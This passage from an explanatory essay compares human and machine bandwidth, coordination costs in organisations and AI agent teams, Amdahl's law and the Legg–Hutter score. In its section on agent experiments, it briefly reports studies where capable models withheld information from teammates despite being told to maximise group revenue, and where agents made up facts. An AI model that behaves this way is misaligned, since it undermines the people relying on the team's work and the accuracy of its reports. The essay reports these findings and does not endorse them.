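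Electricity would also be a small part of the cost of each machine. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1-kilowatt machine costs 10 cents an hour to power, and a 100-kilowatt machine costs 10 dollars. Cannell, who thinks the brain is close to its physical limits, made the similar point that employing a person costs tens of thousands of times more than the energy the person runs on. The chips would cost more than their electricity, but that is a constraint from budgets and factories rather than a limit on intelligence.

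Energy limits how many such machines can run at once. A billion of them at 1 kilowatt each would draw a terawatt, about 20 times what the world's data centres drew in 2024 and about 5% of humanity's total energy use.

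## How fast one human mind takes in, processes and passes on information

The premise about human thought has two parts, energy and bandwidth. Bandwidth varies by a factor of hundreds of millions, depending on whether one measures the signals neurons exchange inside the brain, the information the senses supply to it, the deliberate thought that selects what to do, or the speech that carries ideas to other people.

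*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by the Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister, reviews measurements made over most of a century. Most of the figures in the table come from this review or follow from it.

| | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Spikes sent within the cortex | up to about 6 billion |
| Light detectors of one eye | about 1.6 billion |
| Deliberate thought and action | about 10 |
| Speech | 13 to 39, depending on the method |

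### Signals in the brain and from the senses

A spike carries about 2 bits from one neuron to the next. By Lennie's figures, the 19 billion neurons of the cortex send a total of about 3 billion spikes a second, or 6 billion bits. The true figure is lower because neurons often carry overlapping information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that synapses across the whole brain receive 18 to 640 trillion signals a second, but these are copies of the same spikes and add no new information.

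To estimate how much information the eye takes in, Zheng and Meister started with a single cone, one of the cells that detect light in daytime. Its voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and it can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel multiplies that frequency by the logarithm of the ratio of signal power to noise power. This gives 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits per second, which comes to about 1.6 billion bits per second for the eye's 6 million cones. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and even at 50 spikes a second each, they could transmit only about 100 million bits per second. The retina therefore removes at least nine-tenths of the information before the signal leaves the eye.

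### The estimate of 10 bits per second

To measure behaviour in the same units, Zheng and Meister asked how many different things a person might do in the next second. The uncertainty about the action is its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of action i. Eight equally likely actions, for example, have an entropy of 3 bits. The information in the behaviour is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

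where H(A) is the uncertainty about the action A beforehand, and H(A|C) is what remains for someone who knows the context C, including the task. If the person makes no mistakes, nothing remains. Differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key, count as noise.

An expert typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit on average, compared with almost 5 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which also gives 10 bits because 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰.

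Slow fingers might explain that result, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates perception from movement. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In a recent world record of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long looking as turning, which suggests that the hands are not much slower than the mind.

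The headline figure is only an order of magnitude, because figures for other tasks range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. The rate is 5 when people memorise binary digits for five minutes, 7 when they play top-level Tetris and 18 when they memorise a shuffled pack of cards. It is 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising drawings shown for half a second.

The eye takes in a billion bits per second, 100 million times the 10 bits per second of human behaviour. Zheng and Meister call this ratio possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science. Part of it comes from how they count, because they include every difference a cone can register but only the differences in behaviour that matter to the task. Measuring at the optic nerve instead of the cones still leaves a ratio of 10 million.

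### Objections to the estimate

Zheng and Meister argue that people take in less of a scene at a glance than many think. Taking in the whole scene would need far more than 10 bits per second. They point out that sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the point of gaze, and that people who close their eyes at a dinner party can describe little of the room. Zheng and Meister make a similar argument about an artist known for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. If the artist correctly recalled 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, that would be only about 4 bits per second.

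Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University who published a critique with Andrew Pruszynski in 2025, made the stronger objection that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he told The New York Times (2024), would give a vastly higher rate. If keeping one's balance meant setting each of 100 muscles independently to one of eight levels ten times a second, that alone would take 3,000 bits per second. Sauerbrei still called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

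Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains why the two rates can differ so much. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. For each turn, the solver must also position the fingers, adjust the grip and correct the movement by touch. The spinal cord, the cerebellum and practised routines handle this work, but the estimate counts only the decision. Similarly, a few words can convey a great deal because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation.

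The rate also varies with the task. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021), Lam and Zénon had participants follow a target whose movements were partly predictable. They separated the predictable part from the corrections that participants made when the target surprised them, and found that the corrections carried more information as the task became harder. By contrast, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) found a ceiling of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the processes that select what reaches conscious attention. The researchers varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long they stayed visible, then calculated the capacity from how accurately people responded.

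The number of bits in an answer is also a poor measure of the work behind it. A chess player who thinks hard for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A computer that searched a billion positions to choose the same move would also have produced 5 bits.

The defensible claim is that people doing deliberate tasks choose among alternatives at a few bits to a few tens of bits per second. This does not imply that the brain as a whole computes at that rate, and Jiang considers it an open question whether a faster stream of plans or meanings underlies those choices.

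### One line of thought at a time

Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, and a person faced with two competing tasks has to delay one of them. If people could think many thoughts at once, they could make up for choosing slowly. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would make the discrepancy much smaller.

Neither the number of neurons nor the brain's energy supply obviously forces people to think about one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister describe a circuit model with just 2,000 neurons that makes simple perceptual decisions much as monkeys do. Lennie estimates that the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to signal strongly at once. That is still about 60 million neurons, enough for 30,000 such circuits, though real thought surely needs more than this simple circuit.

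This limit may come from evolution. The earliest nervous systems probably steered an animal towards food and away from danger. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it has little use for a brain that pursues several routes at once. Human thought may have inherited this design of following one route at a time. If so, intelligence does not require the limit, and a machine need not have it.

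Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly to let people and computers exchange information faster. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's own brain would communicate through such an implant at about 10 bits per second, no faster than by telephone. The implants they reviewed were slower. One decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded intended speech at 62 words a minute. Jiang expects better implants to raise these speeds by reducing errors and predicting words, which would greatly help paralysed patients. But an implant that picks up more of the brain's activity also picks up words a person considered and rejected, so the user still has to choose which words to send.

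### Speech

People share ideas without tools mainly through speech. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found an average information rate of about 39 bits per second in recordings of 17 languages, despite large differences between the languages. Dan Dediu, one of the researchers, told Language Magazine that Japanese and Spanish speakers produce about 50% more syllables a second than Vietnamese and Thai speakers.

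Faster languages put less information into each syllable. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, syllables carry 5 to 8 bits, depending on how hard the next one is to guess. To reach 39 bits per second, a speaker needs nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, but only about five at 8 bits each.

This seems to conflict with the 13 bits per second that Zheng and Meister give for a lecturer speaking 160 words a minute, but the two figures measure different things. Coupé and colleagues measured the information in the sequence of syllables, much of which a listener could predict from the words and the topic. The 2025 paper *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of words, which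 is closer to what a listener learns than the syllable figure is.

### The delay across a brain and across a data centre

In Legg's table, machines had a ten-million-fold advantage in signal speed, but how much of it they can use depends on how far their signals have to travel. A nerve signal moving at 30 metres per second takes 4 milliseconds to travel 12 centimetres, roughly the distance across a brain. Light in an optical fibre, moving at about 200 million metres per second, crosses a 100-metre hall in half a microsecond.

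4 milliseconds ÷ 0.5 microseconds = 8,000

The machine's signals travel almost seven million times faster than the brain's, but they also travel over 800 times farther, so the practical advantage is in the thousands. Network switches reduce that advantage. If they add 1.5 microseconds to the journey, it falls to a factor of 2,000.

A processor running at 3 billion cycles a second completes 1,500 cycles while it waits for a message from the other end of the hall. A program that must constantly exchange data between distant chips will therefore spend much of its time waiting. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) points out that moving information takes time in brains and computers alike, so any calculation of a system's speed has to include the distances within it. The distances within a single chip are only centimetres, so the machine keeps most of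 its advantage there.

Neurons also have to trade speed against accuracy. *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* (2022) notes that some neurons convey a few bits quickly and others convey many bits slowly, but neurons that convey many bits quickly take a lot of resources and are rare. A person takes hundreds of milliseconds to press the right button when one of several lamps lights up, many times longer than a signal takes to cross the brain.

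### How fast language models read and write

Language models read far faster than people. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds. A person reading 28 to 45 characters a second needs three to five hours for one book of 100,000 words. Models can also process much more text at once. Several accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, although they don't use every part of such a long text equally well. A human reader takes in seven to nine letters each time the eyes pause and relies on memory for the rest.

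Language models write more slowly than they read. Commercial models typically produce about 50 to a few hundred tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 4,500 words a minute, while an expert typist types 120 and a lecturer speaks 160. Counted in the same way as typing, the model's output is about 375 bits per second, nearly 40 times the typist's.

Models read faster than they write because of the way they produce text:

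1. The model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before.
2. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one.
3. The system adds that token to the text and runs the model again.

Chips can process in parallel many of the tokens a model reads, because all of them are already available. The model's output has to be generated one token at a time, since each new token depends on the previous one.

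This also limits how quickly a model can reason. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of successive steps in a single pass. For longer reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division on paper. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second goes through 10,000 layers a second. Bostrom put the brain at about a hundred sequential steps a second. On this rough comparison, the model is about a hundred times faster at sequential steps, whereas the clock speeds of chips and neurons would suggest ten million times.

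A language model produces tokens far more slowly than its chip completes cycles, mostly because moving data takes time. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, and the chip's memory delivers 10 trillion bytes a second, roughly what a high-end AI chip can do. Reading all the parameters once takes 10 milliseconds, so a model that reads them all for each token can produce at most 100 tokens a second. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second completes 20 million cycles in those 10 milliseconds.

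Engineers can speed up a single train of thought by dividing the model among several chips, or by having a small model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Serving more users is much easier, because once a chip has fetched a parameter, it can apply it to many conversations. A data centre therefore gains more from running many trains of thought than from speeding one up, as Cannell also expected.

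Even so, the difference in speed matters in practice. A model that reasons for 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second finishes in 17 minutes. A person speaking the same text at 160 words a minute would take almost eight hours. The comparison may overstate the model's advantage, because people don't put every step of their thinking into words, and a token of a model's reasoning may achieve less than a word of a person's.

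### Whether a narrow channel makes people think better

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, draws a different lesson from the slowness of human communication in *The Atomic Human* (2024). Lawrence defines an embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = internal processing capacity ÷ rate of communication

Genewein and colleagues summarise the argument. People can compute a great deal but communicate very little, so they have to build rich internal models of the world and of one another. They also need abstractions, which let one word such as "debt" stand for a long history of promises and payments. A machine that can transmit everything has less need to pick out what matters, so it might never learn to form such abstractions, or might form very different ones.

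In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) make a similar case from neuroscience, arguing that neurons with limited capacity have to represent the structure of a situation rather than all its details. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Each added disc greatly increases the number of possible positions, but the rules stay the same, so a player who has understood them can cope with a taller stack.

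Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and an output of 10 bits per second give a person an embodiment factor of roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per bit. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 5 × 10¹⁰ per bit. The human factor is about 2,000 times higher, which fits Lawrence's description. But if the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, it uses about a hundred times more computation for each bit of the answer, and the human factor is then only about 20 times higher. A machine's embodiment factor therefore depends partly on choices made by its designers and users.

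Large models learn abstractions from human text. Genewein and colleagues observe that training on human data seems to produce models that can reason with human concepts, though they doubt that this fully answers Lawrence. AI systems have also used those concepts to prove new results, including one about the equations of fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues cite. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that a machine with a wide channel cannot handle abstractions.

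A weaker claim is still possible, because human text was written by people who can take in and process only so much information at a time. They had already found and named the useful concepts, so models trained on their text may benefit from this limit without having it themselves. A better test would be whether a system that learned from raw measurements alone could form useful concepts of its own. Whether it could also find concepts that no person would have thought of is a separate question.

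Limited storage can also encourage abstraction during training, even when a model can take in information quickly. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A model with 100 billion parameters would have one parameter for every 150 of those tokens, too few to memorise them all, so it does better by learning regularities. For example, there are 10²⁰ ways to choose two numbers of up to ten digits, and a general method for adding them takes far less space than a list of every sum.

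People still seem to learn more from less data. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone taking in information at a memory champion's rate, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. At the same 1 bit per character, Llama 3's training text contains nearly 2,000 times as much. Lawrence and Cohen may be right that scarcity helped make human learning so efficient. But engineers who want that benefit can limit what a machine stores or transmits and lift the limit later, which people can't do with their own brains.

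## How well groups of people and groups of machines coordinate

People get past the limits of a single brain by dividing up work and writing down results, as they do when designing an airliner. AI should therefore be compared with organisations as well as individuals, as in the test for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues propose. But an organisation of 50,000 people does not think 50,000 times better than one person. Its members have to share what they know through writing and speech, and speech carries only about 39 bits per second.

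### What slows down groups of people

If everyone in a group of n people may need to talk to everyone else, each person has n − 1 possible partners. Multiplying by n counts every pair twice, so the number of channels is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten people have 45 pairwise communication channels, 100 people have 4,950, and 50,000 people have about 1.25 billion. A group that grows tenfold has roughly a hundred times as many channels.

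Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose ten programmers need two more months to finish a program, which is 20 person-months of work. Their company hires five more, and each spends the first month learning from a different member of the original team, so only five people make progress that month. All 15 work on the program in the second month and finish it then, as the original ten would have. But the team now has 105 communication channels instead of 45, and if the added communication takes any time, the project finishes later than it would have without the new staff.

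Large organisations avoid most of the communication channels by arranging people in a hierarchy. If everyone except the person at the top reports to one manager, 100 people need only 99 channels, but they lose information. A chief executive who listened to people speaking at 160 words a minute for eight hours would hear about 77,000 words a day. In a firm of 200,000, that is one word from each employee every two or three days, so the executive has to rely on summaries of summaries. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Google's Sundar Pichai, who sees filtered reports and dashboards and cannot absorb the full context of decisions made by hundreds of teams.

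Experienced people can't hand over their skills directly. When a surgeon retires, the hospital loses decades of experience, and a successor needs years to build it up. Patel points out that top achievers in many fields are getting older, perhaps because it now takes longer to learn what others already know.

Members of an organisation also have their own interests. Economists call it a principal–agent problem when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but wants something different. For example, a department head might exaggerate the department's needs to protect its budget. Firms spend a lot on contracts, audits and bonuses to limit such conflicts, and faster communication alone would not remove them.

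### Dunbar's number

Many people believe that the brain sets a definite limit on the size of human groups. The British anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed in the early 1990s that a person can maintain stable relationships with only about 150 others. He had found that primate species with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, tend to live in larger groups, and he extended that trend to humans. Some villages, military units and Christmas card lists are roughly that size, and the Swedish Tax Authority reorganised its offices to stay below it.

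Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more data and newer methods. Closely related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so a chimpanzee and a bonobo don't count as independent evidence. Statisticians can correct for this in more than one way, and the estimate depends on the method they choose.

| Method | Estimated human group size | Widest range of 95% intervals |
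|---|---|---|
| Dunbar's original line | about 150 | |
| Bayesian models | 69 to 109 | 4 to 520 |
| Generalised least squares | 16 to 42 | 2 to 336 |

A range from 4 to 520 fits almost any group, and Lindenfors and colleagues conclude that giving a single number is futile. They add that the method estimates an average group size, whereas people usually quote the result as a maximum. Defenders of the link between brains and group size reply that many of the conflicting studies contain statistical mistakes. But we could infer little about people from even a perfect fit to the primate data, because writing, laws and job titles let strangers cooperate. Human coordination is slow because of the number of channels between people and the rate of speech, whether or not there is a limit of 150.

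### Copying a trained system

A trained model is a file of numbers. Its owner can load the file onto a thousand machines, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. Genewein and colleagues note that the owner can also save a copy partway through a job, stop it, and resume it later.

Copying a trained AI removes the month of training in the Brooks example. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company with capable artificial researchers could run about 20 times as many of them within hours by taking computers off other work. Recruiting and educating 20 times as many human scientists would take many years. A company can also afford to spend a great deal on training the original AI, because it pays once and every copy benefits.

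### Merging what the copies learn

Copies become more useful still if they can learn separately and then combine the results. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). A neural network's parameters, also called weights, set how strongly each unit influences others. Many identical copies can learn together as follows:

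1. All copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy studies different data and calculates how it would change each weight to do better on that data.
3. The copies average their proposed changes, and every copy applies the average.

If three copies of a model share a weight of 0.50, and training each on different data gives changes of +0.03, +0.01 and −0.01, the average change is +0.01 and all three move to 0.51. The copies are still identical, and each has learned something from the others' data.

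Brains can't share weights because no two have the same wiring. One person's synapse strengths would be meaningless in another person's head. Hinton calls this kind of knowledge mortal because it dies with the hardware. A teacher can pass it on only by getting a student to imitate the teacher's answers, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. He says weight sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

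The difference in speed is easy to calculate. An update to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

- At 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data-centre link, it takes 160 seconds.
- At 39 bits per second, the rate of speech, it takes about 13,000 years.

Many copies can average their updates without a channel between every pair by forming a ring in which each machine passes partial sums to its neighbour. Each machine then sends about twice as much data as the update contains, however many machines take part, so the exchange takes a little over five minutes at the same speed. Training runs average updates much more often than that, which is one reason data centres connect their AI chips with far faster links.

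The 13,000 years is not an estimate of how long a person would need to teach the same material. Much of an update is redundant, and CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as counting only about one bit per connection, which would cut the time to about 800 years. People also teach without transmitting the state of their synapses. Someone can read a 100,000-word textbook aloud in about ten hours, and a listener who already knows the basics may learn a great deal from it. Stellar Moments, a summary of one of Hinton's lectures, makes a more modest comparison between 100 bits for a sentence and a billion bits for a shared update, a factor of ten million.

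OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean commentary, questions whether AI copies really learn and share everything instantly. It points out that chatbots generally do not change their weights while they talk to users. Companies do most of the training before they release a model, and a chatbot that seems to remember an earlier conversation is usually rereading stored text. The commentary adds that two copies may propose opposite changes to the same weight.

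The point about chatbots is correct, but it concerns how companies use the method. The method itself works, since averaging across many chips is a standard part of training. The problem of opposite changes is more serious. If only one copy among 10,000 learns a fact, its proposed change enters the average at a ten-thousandth of its strength. Training copes with this through many repetitions and larger steps, but a single discovery does not spread at full strength in one exchange. That copy would share the fact faster by writing it in a document for the others to read.

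Learning from recordings of another agent's experience has its own pitfall, which Genewein and colleagues mention briefly. A recording may show what the agent did without showing why. For example, a system that learns to drive from silent video might see a car brake but miss the siren that the driver was responding to.

### Fully automated firms

Patel imagines how a company could use these abilities if AI could do every job in it. Copies of one excellent manager could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central model would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned. The company could also copy a team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. It might spend $100 billion a year on computing for the chief executive's role alone, because a slightly better decision in that role could be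 worth billions.

Patel expects such firms to grow larger than present ones. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist to save the cost of arranging every piece of work through the market. A firm that coordinates at lower cost can therefore take on more work before buying from others becomes the better choice. A successful firm made of software could also copy itself, which companies can't do today because their skills and habits are in their employees' heads.

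Patel thinks that copies of one manager would have no principal–agent problem among themselves, but that the problem would return in a worse form between the firm and its shareholders, who would understand very little of what the firm was doing. A huge firm might also make excellent plans for conditions that no longer exist, so Patel expects markets to remain necessary as a check. Patel gives this speculative essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

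Genewein and colleagues argue more cautiously for a similar conclusion. In their view, a group of human-level systems could amount to a superintelligence even if no member were cleverer than a person, much as a research institute solves problems that no single scientist could. Machines that communicate quickly would need fewer layers of management, and an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Alternatively, the systems could trade with each other in a market, where prices would coordinate them without anyone in charge.

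In their account, human groups do better than individuals for two main reasons: members work in parallel, and they know different things. Machines can clearly work in parallel. They say it is an open question whether copies of one model can know different things. They observe that the gains from today's AI teams often come from parallel work, and that specialisation is often superficial, since it may only mean telling one general model to act as a lawyer and another as an accountant.

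### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether teams of AI agents beat single ones. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as web search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their results without checking them.
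- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the problem with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents got the same tools, instructions and total computation budget. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

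| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Computer administration | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Teams lowered the success rate by 0.3% on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. The financial work divided naturally. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. With a coordinator, the success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

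The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on a grid and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up computation that the task needed.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. However, one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent on office work, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The researchers could predict the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back for testing.

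Communication grew faster than the teams did. The number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, roughly followed

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. Doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3, close to the factor of four for pairwise channels. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, compared with an average of 7.2 for one. Human groups are evidently not alone in having to pay for coordination.

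These results are evidence against the assumption that more agents are always better, but they are weaker evidence against AI collectives in general. The teams had to share a fixed budget that averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, a few thousand words of reasoning, whereas a company that runs a million copies adds a budget for each one. The experiment also used at most nine agents at a time, and its models are now more than a year old. Kim and colleagues leave open whether much larger groups would begin to specialise and organise themselves, or whether communication overhead would outweigh the benefits.

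Other experiments have looked at where teams go wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a study in which Cemri and colleagues tested seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. Teams often did hardly better than single agents, and the study identified 14 kinds of failure, such as unclear roles, lost information and stopping too early. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of models attempted problems that each could solve alone. They did worse together, and failures tended to begin when an agent made up a fact that neither partner had been given. These results are far from the nearly perfect communication that Patel expects, although Patel was writing about future systems that exchange internal states directly instead of text.

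More capable models do not necessarily cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which agents could help each other at no cost and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the communication, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Sharing the same weights and instructions therefore does not guarantee that copies of a model will act in the group's interest.

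Some of these failures may disappear with better training. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams depend on elaborate written instructions to models, and predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork instead. People practice working with others for years, so a model trained mostly to solve problems alone may be a poor guide to how well machines can coordinate. Larger numbers of agents could also bring new problems, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about how they will behave when they interact.

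### Identical copies make the same mistakes

A group can correct its members' errors only if they don't all make the same ones. Suppose an agent answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If 11 such agents err independently and go with the majority, they are right about 99% of the time. If they are copies that always agree, they are right 80% of the time, however many copies there are.

Real agents lie between these extremes. When n agents make estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is as good as averaging

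n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of agents is worth at most two independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.1, at most ten. People who share an education and read the same newspapers have this problem as well, but copies of one model share all of their training.

Developers can make copies of a model differ by giving them different information, or they can combine models from different companies, but neither is a sure remedy. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their strongest member.

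A team with different abilities also has to use them. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert member's performance, even when the expert was identified. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. But compromising also made it harder for a hostile member to mislead the team.

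Shared errors matter less when a computer can check the answers. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds is above 99.99%, and a proof checker can pick out a correct proof. This may be partly why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. But the attempts have to differ. If the proof requires an idea that the model never generates, every copy will fail.

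### Duplicated work and waiting

Agents that do not know what the others are doing often do the same work twice. Kim and colleagues found that the work of agents on a team overlapped by 41 to 50%. Some overlap helps catch errors, but a team that repeats half its work loses much of the benefit of being a team. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares such teams with networks of computers, whose engineers have long dealt with similar problems. For example, if two agents change the same file at once, one may overwrite the other's work or leave the program in a state that neither intended.

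A team also has to wait for its slowest member. If three agents working in parallel take 5, 6 and 30 minutes, the team needs 30 minutes plus the time to divide the work and combine the results. One agent doing all three jobs would need 41 minutes, so it is faster if that overhead exceeds 11 minutes. *SquidAgent* (2026) proposes a system that makes this comparison before it splits a job. The system counts tokens instead of minutes because an agent's speed depends on things that are hard to predict, such as how busy the servers are.

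The best size for a team may therefore be small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) compared teams of agents of different sizes building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, and better ways of organising agents might change the best size.

### Amdahl's law

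Even a team with perfect communication can't speed up steps that have to happen one after another. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described the resulting limit. If a fraction s of a job is serial and n workers share the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

Take a job that would keep one worker busy for 100 hours, 5 of which are serial.

| Workers | Hours needed | Speed-up |
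|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 20 |

Going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves less than an hour, and no number of workers can make the job more than 20 times faster.

Coordination makes the limit stricter. If each worker on the team adds 0.1 hours of coordination to the same job, the total time is 5 + 95/n + 0.1n hours, which is shortest with about 31 workers, at 11.2 hours. A 32nd worker would slow the job down. If machines cut coordination time per worker to a tenth of that, the fastest team would have about 97 members and finish in about 7 hours. Better communication makes larger teams worthwhile, but it doesn't shorten the 5 hours of serial work.

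Amdahl's law applies equally to human teams. It limits what a team can gain from more workers, but not what it can gain from faster ones. A machine ten times as fast at every step would finish the serial part in half an hour. Large organisations also take on larger jobs instead of doing the same job faster, and the serial share of a larger job may be smaller. For example, a publisher with 1,000 writers can produce 1,000 novels in the time one writer needs for one, even though it can't produce a single novel in a day.

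Genewein and colleagues propose a test in which a superintelligence must do in a year what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten. Passing it could require faster machines, not just more of them. If a tenth of the experts' project consists of steps that must follow one another, those steps would take the whole year at human speed, leaving no time for the rest however many machines were added. Language models can already write out a chain of reasoning about 28 times as fast as a person can speak it. At that rate, the steps would take about two weeks if they consisted purely of thinking and the machines thought as well per word as the experts. If the steps consisted of waiting for the results of experiments, they would still take a year.

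## Whether more computing power produces more intelligence

Using more machines or faster ones helps only if the extra computation leads to better answers. So the premise that more resources yield more intelligence depends on how much ability rises when computing power rises tenfold. Measuring this requires a scale of ability, and the most general one is the Legg–Hutter score.

### The Legg–Hutter score and AIXI

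For an agent π, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed so far.
- E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. An environment takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so it can represent a maze, a card game or a job.
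- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Mastering a single complex game such as Go therefore adds almost nothing to the score. To score highly, an agent must do well in many environments, which it can do only by learning the rules of each from experience.

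In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It finds every program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
2. For every possible plan, it calculates the reward under each program and takes the weighted average.
3. It carries out the first action of the best plan, discards the programs that predicted a different result, and starts again.

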